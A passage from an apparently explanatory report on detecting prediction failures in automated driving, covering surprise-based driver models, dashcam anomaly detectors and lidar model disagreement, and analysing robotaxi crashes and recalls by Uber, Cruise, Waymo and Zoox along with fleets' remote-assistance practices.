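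Next, the model generates 75 possible futures for the other car. It favours those that obey the traffic rules, but it relaxes this assumption once the other car starts to break them. It then rates the driver's current plan over the next six seconds, taking account of collisions, safety margins, speed, lane position and the effort of braking or steering. The rating feeds a running total:

surprise = best possible rating − expected rating of the current plan

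new evidence = old evidence + λ × surprise

where λ is a constant that sets how fast evidence builds up. When the evidence reaches 1, the driver abandons the plan and searches for a new one. If each step adds 0.05, this takes four seconds. If each step adds 0.25, it takes 0.8 seconds, so the driver responds faster to more urgent conflicts.

The sum resembles a CUSUM with nothing subtracted at each step, so even small amounts of surprise eventually trigger a search for a new plan. This does little harm in a model of planning, but it would cause false alarms in a warning system. Schumann and colleagues mention letting the surprise decay as a possible improvement.

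Surprise in this model measures how bad the plan's expected result is, so it is also not a prediction error. When the pedestrian in the park suddenly runs, surprise does not rise, because the run does not make the driver's plan any worse.

### How well the model fits human drivers

In the first test, a lead car braked in front of the simulated driver. In one run, both cars were travelling at 54 km/h with a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The driver took 1.4 seconds to respond: 0.6 to perceive the braking, 0.6 to gather enough evidence and 0.2 to move a foot between the pedals. Across 896 runs, response times increased with the time gap, much as they do in a meta-analysis of human studies. Response times stayed at about one second when the gap was 1.5 seconds or less, and the model crashed in some runs with a gap of half a second.

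The second test used data from a driving simulator in Leeds, where an oncoming car swerved into the participant's lane at one of three angles. Most people avoided a collision when the angle was steep or shallow. At the medium angle, most collided, probably because they couldn't tell which side would be free. The model reproduced this pattern, colliding in 82.3% of its medium-angle runs. When the researchers had it evaluate ten times as many plans, the collision rate fell to 51.6%. The model matched the typical response times but not how steering times varied with the angle. In the shallow case, it usually steered at least half a second later than people did.

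These two comparisons are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had tuned 13 parameters by hand to match them. The third test is more convincing because they kept those parameters fixed. In a Canadian simulator study, a car turned right into the participant's lane without giving way, either from a standstill or without stopping first. The model's median response times were mostly within 0.2 seconds of the human ones, and like the participants, it often crashed when the other car didn't stop. The human data consist of only 26 first encounters for each version. About 10% of the people facing the car that didn't stop crashed without noticeably reacting, possibly because they were distracted, and the model doesn't represent distraction.

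None of the tests ran the model on a recording of a conflict on a real road. They used real driving data only as summaries of how quickly and how hard people brake. The model is also limited to one other vehicle, which never reacts to the driver.

Removing parts of the model also produced results relevant to alarms. Without the gradual build-up of evidence, the simulated driver responded much faster and avoided every crash with the car that turned without stopping. But it crashed in most of the shallow-angle runs in the Leeds scenario, because it braked so early that it stopped in the other car's path and could no longer steer out of the way. Without the assumption that others obey the rules, the simulated driver resolved nearly every conflict at the Canadian junction but was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic.

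Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it as a benchmark for how well its automated driving system avoids crashes. ReD represents a careful and competent human facing the same conflict. The surprise it calculates is that of this simulated human, not of the software driving the car, and it is not used as an alarm in the robotaxi. Waymo notes that ReD needs no hand-written rules or human labels, so the company could apply it to thousands of scenarios.

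### Accidents filmed by dashcams

Measuring a detection rate takes far more than two events. *An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors in Autonomous Driving* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of a detector, Xen, on 1,490 dashcam videos from DoTA, a public collection. Each video contains one anomaly, such as a collision or a car leaving the road. Xen learned what is normal from 3,275 other videos, using only the part of each before anything went wrong.

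It combines three "experts", only two of which make forecasts:

- The scene expert predicts the next image from the previous four and measures the error. It also reconstructs the depth and motion in the scene, because a car that slides slowly into the one ahead produces images that are easy to predict.
- The interaction expert reconstructs how pairs of road users move relative to each other. Two cars may each move smoothly while heading for a collision.
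- The behaviour expert predicts where each road user will appear in the image over the next second. Its score is the spread among forecasts made at different times for the same moment.

Ji and colleagues based the behaviour expert's score on the spread of the forecasts instead of the prediction error, because earlier work had found that the spread detects anomalies better. They divide the spread by the object's height in the image, since nearby objects move across more pixels. Without this correction, the expert's AUROC fell from 0.684 to 0.667. A Kalman filter then smooths and combines the scores, treating each as a noisy measurement of how likely an anomaly is.

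Many earlier studies rescaled each video's scores to run from 0 to 1. This builds in the assumption that every video contains an anomaly, and it can't be done while a car is driving because the highest score may be still to come. Ji and colleagues give an example with two five-frame videos in which the last three frames are anomalous. The scores are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.6 in the first video and 1.2, 1.0, 1.6, 2.0 and 1.8 in the second. The AUROC is a perfect 1 with rescaling but 0.75 without it, because the normal frames of the second video score higher than the anomalous frames of the first.

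The table gives AUROCs without rescaling. The middle column covers anomalies that involve the car with the camera.

| Method | All videos | Camera car involved | Only others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | 0.587 | 0.639 | 0.512 |
| Image prediction | 0.679 | 0.730 | 0.608 |
| Spread of position forecasts | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.656 |
| Best earlier combination | 0.684 | 0.734 | 0.613 |
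| Xen, scene expert only | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.645 |
| Xen, scene and interaction | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.691 |
| Xen, all three experts | 0.751 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

Image prediction clearly beat image reconstruction, which is some evidence that forecasts add information on real roads. Image prediction worked less well for accidents between other road users, which may change only a small part of the image. Measuring the spread of position forecasts, by contrast, requires another road user to track. When the camera car itself went out of control, this measure had an AUROC of 0.441, worse than guessing.

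Even the full version of Xen is far from good enough for an alarm in a car. Every test video contains an anomaly, so the test also can't measure how often Xen would raise an alarm on uneventful drives.

DoTA's labels are a further problem because they mark an anomaly as starting only when it becomes inevitable, often shortly before the impact. An alarm one second before that point counts as false, while an alarm after it counts as correct even though the accident can no longer be avoided. The training videos follow the same rule, so Xen learned to treat the last moments in which a driver could still have prevented the accident as normal driving. In one test video, the camera car drives into two roadblocks. The image-prediction method's score rose only after the collision, whereas Xen's rose earlier because the reconstruction of depth and motion had already become poor.

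### When two models disagree

Recordings can also reveal mistakes that cause no accident. *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, 2025), a dissertation from Karlsruhe, compares two systems that label each lidar point as static or moving. One learned from human labels, while the other learned without labels to predict how far each point will move by the next scan. The second system subtracts the car's own motion, groups the points into objects, and counts an object as moving if its median speed is above 1.1 metres per second. When the two systems disagree about an object, at least one is wrong.

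Bogdoll inspected 20,350 frames of ordinary driving in Karlsruhe from the KITTI dataset. The systems disagreed on just under 5% of the points they both labelled. In some of these cases, the system trained on human labels had classified a moving cyclist or walking pedestrians as static. It also repeatedly had trouble at red lights and with cars parked directly ahead. The self-taught system often labelled static objects as moving when the car turned or drove over a speed bump, and it often labelled fast oncoming cars on highways as static.

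According to Bogdoll, the method found failures most often in seemingly normal situations, partly because the manual inspection covered only ordinary driving. The finding still matters because an OOD detector would be unlikely to flag a cyclist on a German street, and a planner that treats the cyclist as a static object may leave too little room.

Disagreement was more common around unusual objects, rising to about 27% of points on KITTI frames selected for such objects. But disagreement was a poor way to locate them, since the systems may also disagree about a familiar object or agree about an unusual one. Across 1,412 frames from three datasets, the F1 score was 17.5%, and on the dataset with the sparsest lidar data it was below 1%.

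The two systems can also be wrong together, like the members of an ensemble. Bogdoll found a few such cases, including two walking pedestrians whom both systems labelled as static. The method covers only points within 25 metres and in view of the front camera, and a car at 50 km/h travels that distance in 1.8 seconds. It is therefore better suited to searching recordings for training examples than to warning a moving car.

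The same approach can compare whole driving systems. Bogdoll describes a study by Kaljavesi and others that ran a modular and an end-to-end system side by side on a test track and flagged moments when the two systems proposed different paths or speeds. The comparison exposed problems in both. Disagreements about path or speed always concern what the car will do next, unlike disagreements about lidar points.

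### What open-loop recordings can't show

All these tests were open-loop, unlike the closed-loop simulator tests. A recording can show that an alarm came two seconds before a crash, but not whether the alarm would have prevented the crash.

One unknown is how the car would have responded. In the first example, the lead car brakes hard 30 metres ahead. If the alarm comes after 0.8 seconds and the brakes take another 0.2 seconds to act, an automated car that can match the lead car's 6 metres per second squared stops with 16 metres to spare. With the same alarm and warning time, but worn tyres that limit it to 3 metres per second squared, it needs practically all of the 30 metres.

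Having time to respond doesn't guarantee that a driver can avoid a crash either. In the Leeds experiment, the oncoming car began to swerve at the same time to collision in all three versions, yet most drivers escaped in two and most crashed in the third. An alarm at the start of the swerve would have given drivers the same warning time in all three, but it wouldn't have indicated which way to steer.

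Recordings of ordinary traffic also give incomplete evidence about false alarms. They show how often a monitor would have interrupted the drive, but not whether sudden braking would have caused a rear-end collision, because the car behind can't react to braking that didn't happen in the recording.

Researchers can rebuild a recorded conflict in a simulator and let the alarm change how the car drives, but they have to assume how everyone else would have reacted. They can replay real crashes this way with Waymo's reference driver, although in the version Schumann and colleagues published, the other vehicle doesn't react.

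## What crash reports and recalls show

Crash investigations and recall filings describe cases in which a driving system acted on a wrong forecast and hit something. Such cases are rare in recordings of ordinary traffic. In the United States, a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles notifies the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. A robotaxi company owns its cars and can usually fix them with new software instead of a workshop visit. It often files the recall notice after every car has received the update.

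The filings list the defect, the number of vehicles and the remedy, but not which runtime monitors the cars carried or what those monitors registered. The judgements below about which signal could have fired in time are therefore inferred from the reported events, and the calculations rest on the assumptions stated with them.

The cases are also a biased sample, because a crash that an alarm prevents doesn't lead to a recall. If a monitor caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous prediction errors, NHTSA's files would contain only the one it missed. The monitor's task also looks easier in hindsight, because investigators know which object mattered, while the monitor has to watch dozens that turn out to be harmless. The files can show how a forecast failed, but not how often alarms work or how many false alarms a given threshold would cause.

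### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian without a history

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) with an operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

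| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Software's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Drives along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two forecasts above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Rides along the next lane to the left |
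| 1.5 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Travels in the car's lane |

The software based each forecast on the object's past positions and on a typical goal for its class, such as following the lane. Whenever the class changed, it discarded the past positions. The class "other" had no typical goal, so the software assumed an object newly classified as "other" would stay where it was. The woman walked steadily towards the car's path for more than five seconds, but the software made most of its forecasts as if she had just appeared.

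A prediction error could have given an early warning. If the pedestrian walked at 1.4 metres per second, the forecast made 5.2 seconds before impact, that the object would stay still, would have been wrong by 1.26 metres after 0.9 seconds. If the expected standard deviation of her sideways position was 0.3 metres, that is an error of 4.2 standard deviations, enough to trigger even the strict chi-squared threshold that allows one false alarm an hour. The alarm would have come 4.3 seconds before impact, with the car still about 80 metres away. Stopping from 45 mph takes about 42 metres, even with Uber's limits on automatic braking, which capped deceleration at 7 metres per second squared and restricted how quickly the braking force could build up.

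The alarm would have come a tenth of a second before the software changed the classification. A monitor that followed the software's own object tracks would then have had to restart. Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, the class changed several times, so no track lasted the 0.9 seconds needed for the error to grow large enough to trigger an alarm. The "bicycle" track lasted long enough, but its alarm would have come about 1.6 seconds before impact, too late for a full stop. Braking then would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 27 mph. A monitor that compared stored forecasts with later positions, regardless of the object's current label, would not have had to restart.

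Uncertainty was probably an even better signal. If an object's class changes several times in about a second, the software can't identify it, and a monitor can count those changes without waiting to see whether a forecast was right. The label "other", which the software applied 5.2 seconds before impact, was a crude form of OOD detection. But the designers had made the software assume that objects with this label weren't moving, when an unknown object should have called for more caution. An OOD detector that judged the whole scene might not have raised an alarm, because Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

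The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car covered almost 19 metres in that second. By then, hard braking could only have made the collision less severe, and the system was designed to brake hard only if that could prevent a collision. Instead, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

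Uber's system disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while it was driving the car. In a simulation that assumed ideal sensors, Volvo found that its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. In the successful runs, slowing down gave her time to walk clear, so the car didn't need to stop completely.

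The NTSB named the operator's distraction by a mobile phone as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate safety practices as contributing factors. An attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash. Uber's test fleet of the same Volvo model ran the same software. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision is unavoidable.

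### San Francisco, March 2023: the hidden front of a bus

Five years later, on 23 March 2023, a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 3 April describes how the bus pulled out of a stop in front of the car. The software first detected both sections of the bus, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section hid the front one. Shortly afterwards, the bus began to slow. The software inferred that the hidden front section was still moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late.

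A monitor that compared this forecast with the rear section's measured position would have found a growing error, because the rear section was slowing in plain view directly ahead. Whether the error would have triggered an alarm in time depends on how hard the bus braked, which the filing doesn't include. At 6 metres per second squared, the forecast would have been wrong by 3 metres after one second, or 5.1 standard deviations on the noise assumptions used earlier for a braking lead car. But buses with standing passengers usually brake more gently. At 2 metres per second squared, the error would be 1 metre after one second and 4 metres after two, which is never more than about 2 standard deviations. A chi-squared test at the 99% level would not raise an alarm. A CUSUM could still detect the run of moderate errors, but it would take longer.

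The monitor would also have needed to compare the prediction with the raw position of the part of the bus that the sensors could see. If the tracker combined the visible rear and the assumed front into a single estimate for the whole bus, the assumption could have shifted that estimate forward and made the error look smaller.

Out-of-distribution detection would probably not have helped, since articulated buses are common in San Francisco. An uncertainty estimate could have served as a warning if the forecast had become less certain the longer the bus's front section stayed hidden. Cruise's description suggests that the software instead kept relying on the front section's expected behaviour after losing sight of it.

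A software release on 12 January 2023 introduced the fault, and the recall covered 300 units of the driving system. Cruise installed a fix on 25 March, two days after the crash, and knew of no other collision from the same cause.

### Phoenix, December 2023: one tow truck, two collisions

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix, Arizona, was driving straight in a center turn lane. It was pulling a pickup backwards at an angle, so part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approached from behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

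Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes both collisions to an incorrect prediction of the towed vehicle's movement. It stresses that the pickup stayed at an angle and out of line with the tow truck. The filing doesn't state what the software predicted. The software may have predicted that the pickup would swing into line and clear the lane, or it may have treated the pickup as a separate vehicle that would move in the direction it was facing.

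On either reading, the forecast kept erring in the same direction, which is the pattern a CUSUM detects best. There was probably time to detect it, because the cars and the pickup were travelling the same way at similar speeds. A Waymo car closing at 2 metres per second, for example, would have needed ten seconds to close a gap of 20 metres. Each forecast that the pickup was about to move out of the way would have failed within a second or two, long before contact.

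OOD detection could have raised a warning even sooner, because a pickup travelling backwards and diagonally through traffic looks odd in a single frame. But a detector that judged the pickup and the tow truck separately might have found two ordinary vehicles. It is harder to guess whether the models in an ensemble would have disagreed. If the training data contained no vehicles towed in this way, all the models might have made the same wrong assumption.

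The first car's collision was the most useful signal for the second car. When a car plans for a clear lane and hits something, its prediction was unmistakably wrong, and Waymo's other cars were minutes away from the same pickup. To use that information, the first car would have had to recognise the collision as a failed prediction, and the fleet would have had to share it quickly.

Nobody was injured. The recall covered 444 vehicles, which Waymo updated between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. The company's safety board decided on the recall in February, after several discussions with NHTSA.

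### Las Vegas, April 2025: too confident

On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the underlying problem. When a car creeps out of a driveway at right angles to the road and then stops, a Zoox vehicle travelling faster than 40 mph may make "an inaccurately confident prediction" that the car will continue into its lane. The robotaxi may then plan its path around that prediction, for example by steering to pass behind the car, and be unable to respond in time when the car stops.

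An alarm based on the predictor's own uncertainty would not have gone off, because the predictor assigned high confidence to a wrong prediction. An ensemble's predictions for the car might have differed, but they might also have all been wrong in the same way. An out-of-distribution detector would probably not have flagged the scene, since cars edge out of driveways every day.

An overconfident predictor makes a prediction-error alarm more sensitive. Suppose the predictor expects a stopped car to pull out at 2 metres per second squared, but the car stays where it is. After one second, the forecast is wrong by 1 metre. If the predictor's standard deviation is only 0.3 metres, d² is 11 and the alarm sounds. If the standard deviation is 0.6 metres, d² is about 2.8 and the alarm does not sound.

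The alarm may still have come too late. At 40 mph, the robotaxi would cover 18 metres while the error built up and another 27 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared, so it would have to be at least 45 metres away when the other car stopped. At 25 mph, 22 metres would be enough. This may be part of why the problem appeared only at higher speeds, although Zoox doesn't explain the limit. A planner that kept enough room for the other car either to pull out or to stop wouldn't have needed the alarm.

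Zoox stopped all driverless operations after the crash. Within two days, it had established through simulation that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and it resumed driving on slower routes. It identified the root cause on 11 April and had updated all the vehicles on public roads by 17 April. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

### San Francisco, October 2023: the wheel slip that stopped the car

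On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath. The crash led to the shutdown of Cruise's driverless service. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines Exponent's timelines with those from a parallel legal inquiry.

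The pedestrian's movement produced a large prediction error well before the Cruise car reached her. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph (35 km/h), 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, while she was moving at 2.6 mph. If she was carried along at the Nissan's speed, half a second later she would have been almost 5 metres from anywhere she could have walked. At that moment, the Cruise car was about 19 metres from the point of impact, travelling at less than 18 mph, and could have stopped in a little over 5 metres. An alarm triggered by her movement could therefore have prevented the second collision if the car had braked in response.

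The car's uncertainty about where she was might also have served as a warning. It lost track of her 2.0 seconds before impact and afterwards identified her only intermittently. She had been a few metres away and had just been hit by another car, so she had to be nearby even if she was not where the system expected her. The system seems to have stopped accounting for her once it lost track, since the car began to accelerate gently again about 1.5 seconds before impact.

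Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) summarises Exponent's findings more favourably, reporting that the car accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This doesn't describe the last two seconds in Koopman's timeline, though it may be true of the time before the first impact. Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided the pedestrian if it had started to brake when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. The car sent the command to brake and steer about half a second after she entered.

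After the collision, the software misclassified the impact as a side impact, which it was programmed to respond to by pulling out of traffic. The car stopped after 1.78 seconds and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

A mismatch in wheel speed caused the final stop, according to the Exponent findings that Koopman cites. At 3.8 seconds after impact, the left front wheel was spinning at perhaps 20 mph, far faster than the car was moving, because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion. At 5.8 seconds, the wheel slip put the system into a degraded mode. Exponent called the result an "immediate stop" but elsewhere described the mode as slowing the car gradually, and the car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. Without the degraded mode, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet (30 metres).

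This is the only case here where the record shows that a signal closely related to prediction error changed what the car did. The car's motion didn't match what its wheels should have produced, which can be detected by comparing wheel speed with vehicle speed, without a learned world model. The signal came four seconds after the car had started to pull over, and it indicated only that something was wrong with the car's motion. The system never recognised that a person was underneath, even though a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout.

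Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) of 2 November covered 950 units and concerned only what the car did after the collision. With the new software, the car would have stayed where it was. The remedy as described did not address the car's earlier failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might end up in its lane. Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so a test drive of ordinary length was unlikely to expose the fault.

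### Hazards that cars detected but did not act on

Better alarms would have added little in some of the recalls from 2025 and 2026, because the cars had already detected the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. A prediction error would not have helped, because standing water does not move, and the car's own motion would have differed from the forecast only once its wheels were in the water.

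The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. On the day of the incident, Waymo began keeping its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely, using weather-related controls and changes to its maps. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the company also paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were entering flooded streets.

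Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers another failure of response, in which cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights set off again before the lights went out. The cars had evidently registered a reason to stop, but they needed a rule that kept them stationary until the lights were off.

The failure behind Zoox's smoke recall was mainly one of detection. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi drove into the scene of an active fire. Heavy smoke obscured the scene, and no cones marked it off. The robotaxi braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, then reversed with guidance from a remote employee. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. The recall covered 105 vehicles. Zoox first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from fires,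 then released new software on 15 July. Zoox found no similar events in its records.

An OOD detector that relies on a generative model's likelihoods might miss smoke, because some of these models assign a high likelihood to simple inputs such as a uniform grey image. A trajectory predictor would have produced no error signal as long as the smoke hid everyone whose movement it might have mispredicted. A world model that forecasts camera images might have done better, because the buildings and vehicles it predicted would have failed to appear as the car approached.

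### Construction zones: failures of both kinds

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 events in which its cars entered freeway construction zones. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway works because the software did not recognise the signs. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. According to the report, the software in those seven cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

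The Phoenix events were therefore failures of detection, while some of those in California may have been failures of response. Errors in predicting how other road users would move were unlikely to provide a warning in Phoenix, since signs and barriers don't move. Comparing sensor data with the map might have worked better. If the map shows an open ramp but the sensors detect a line of cones across it, a monitor could flag the mismatch. It would also flag harmless cones beside the road, so it would have to check whether the cones affected the planned route.

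The recall covered 3,871 vehicles. Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips after the May events, began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways on 25 June. The update was meant to help the car recognize construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Slowing down is a sensible use of an uncertain signal, because the car can do it before a construction zone is confirmed.

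The remedy didn't end the problem. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway, as The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In the department's view, CBS News reports, the incidents occurred despite the corrective measures taken after May.

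Waymo filed another recall, 26E086, on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers all 4,488 of the company's driverless vehicles and lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. None caused a collision or an injury. Waymo had no final fix at the time and had withdrawn its cars from freeways nationwide.

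NHTSA is also investigating whether Waymo's recall update failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Most of the violations happened after the company had reported the update as installed, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Both cases are reasons not to treat a completed recall as proof that a fault is gone, because an update can fix the recorded scenes and still fail when cones or buses are arranged differently.

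### Out of sight

Waymo's other recall filed on 19 November, 26E087, resembles Cruise's bus crash in that the car mishandled something it could no longer see. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. The robotaxi stopped when an officer told it to. Crossing traffic then blocked its view of the officer, the way ahead looked clear, and the car moved forward into a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. The Straits Times confirms that the officer was temporarily hidden and adds that Waymo completed the software update on 6 November.

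The car detected the officer and responded correctly at first, so the problem was what the system retained. A monitor that computes errors only for visible objects would have reported no error, because the officer was no longer included in the comparison. For the monitor to be useful here, the system has to keep forecasting the positions of hidden people and vehicles, with growing uncertainty, and keep following an instruction until something cancels it. A person disappearing behind a passing lorry would then match the forecast, but if the person were still missing after the lorry had moved on, that would be an error worth reporting.

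The bus crash of March 2023 shows that tracking hidden objects isn't enough to prevent a collision. Cruise's software kept forecasting the motion of the hidden front of the bus, but relied on that forecast even when the visible rear contradicted it. Uber's software had the opposite fault and discarded observations that would have shown a person walking steadily across the road.

### When the response is the hazard

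False alarms sometimes lead to recalls too, but only when the car reacts to them dangerously. In August 2024, Cruise recalled every vehicle in the United States with its driving system for unexpected braking (NHTSA recall 24E-067). The cars could brake without good reason if the software mispredicted the path of a vehicle following closely behind, if that vehicle was so close that the sensors became less precise, or if the software reacted wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. The remedy changed perception, prediction and planning, and Cruise's data showed less hard braking afterwards.

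Uber had tried to prevent this kind of braking with its one-second delay, which left the car in Tempe unable to respond to a real emergency. A milder first response, such as easing off the accelerator, would have done little harm if the alarm was false. At 45 mph, decelerating at just 1 metre per second squared, starting 4.3 seconds before impact, would have left the car about 9 metres short of the point of impact when the woman got there, giving her roughly another half second to walk clear.

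## What operating fleets do when the unexpected happens

A company that runs driverless cars can respond to an unexpected event by saving the recording for retraining, having the car request help from a person, or having the car slow down or stop. A false alarm does almost no harm if the company only saves a recording, but may cause a rear-end collision if the car brakes, so a signal too unreliable for braking may still be good enough for choosing training data. Companies describe these responses fairly openly, but give much less detail about the signals that trigger them.

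### Selecting recordings for retraining

Tesla described using prediction errors in this way at an investor event in April 2019. Andrej Karpathy, then its head of AI, said the company had trained a network to predict when a car in the next lane would cut in. Customers' cars sent back recordings of lane changes, and software automatically labelled the moments before each one. Tesla then ran the network in shadow mode, in which it made predictions in customers' cars without influencing the driving. If the network made a prediction error in the strict sense, by predicting a cut-in that didn't happen or missing one that did, the recording could go into the next training set.

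In a conference talk in June 2021, Karpathy listed 221 triggers, conditions that made a car save a short recording. Tesla was collecting examples for a network that estimated the distance and speed of other vehicles from cameras alone. One trigger fired when the camera and radar disagreed, another when a detected object flickered in and out of view, and another when the car ahead had its brake lights on but seemed to be accelerating. Most of these compare two pieces of evidence about the same moment, so they check consistency rather than measure prediction error. Seven rounds of shadow mode produced about a million ten-second clips. Software could then label each clip using its later frames, which often show where a half-hidden car had been.

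These talks don't show which triggers Tesla uses now that it has replaced much of its driving software with a single network. Other companies have used different signals. In 2020, Nvidia described a system that used disagreement among the models in an ensemble to choose which camera images people should label.

Some companies also learn from cars' requests for help. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US senator Edward Markey that it reviews recordings of its remote-assistance sessions to improve its product. In a letter to the same senator, the robotaxi company Motional said that paths its human agents review can become training data when combined with what the car recorded. The agent's answer then serves as a label for an unusual scene. But this method collects only scenes in which the car requested help, so it would miss a confident mistake like the one behind Zoox's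 2025 crash in Las Vegas.

Baidu, which runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go in China and elsewhere, looks for dangerous situations before release. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026) reports that each new version of Baidu's driving model covers more than 700,000 km with a human safety operator on board, and that Baidu releases it to passengers only if no dangerous situation occurs. Driving 700,000 km without one shows with 95% confidence that dangerous situations occur less than once every 233,000 km or so. A fleet that drove a million kilometres a day could still encounter about four a day.

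Baidu wants to move some of this testing into Apollo World, a world model in which simulated road users react to the car. Waymo's engineers can use its world model to test whether the software could have handled a situation differently, according to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*. This resembles the regret calculation described earlier, except that simulated road users can respond to the new action.

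### Asking a person

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that approaches a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. The car sends a question to a human agent, who can watch the live camera feeds, rewind them and view a 3D reconstruction of the scene. The agent may confirm which lane is closed or propose a path. The car's software keeps control throughout, continues to work on the problem while it waits, and can reject the advice.

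In its letter to Markey, Waymo explains that a car may request help in an ambiguous situation even if it could confidently proceed. The software resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers. A request therefore doesn't show that the software was uncertain, that the car needed help, or that a forecast was wrong.

Markey wrote to seven companies in February 2026, and their descriptions of what prompts a request for help are mostly general. Motional's cars request help in "ambiguous or novel" situations, and Nuro's when they encounter uncertainty or something unusual. May Mobility says more specifically that its agents can approve a driving choice that would take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. That limit applies to the vehicle's plan and doesn't measure surprise. None of the seven companies names prediction error, ensemble disagreement or an out-of-distribution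 score as the trigger in its reply.

The letters also omit how often the cars request help, although Markey asked for that figure. Waymo and May Mobility treat it as confidential, and Aurora answered only that it varies. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the senator's findings as a patchwork of safety practices.

Motional reports that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles. By early 2026 the share was about 6%, after the company had improved how its cars change lanes and avoid objects. The number of such requests has probably fallen, but the share could also have shrunk because other requests became more common.

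Remote help is too slow for sudden danger. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds between a car and an agent in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for agents abroad. The agent must also understand the scene and respond, so an answer takes several seconds. A car at 40 mph travels 89 metres in five seconds. Waymo confirms in its letter that requests for remote help are not meant for avoiding collisions. They suit warning signals that appear early, such as an unfamiliar object far ahead, but not the prediction error from a cyclist who has just swerved.

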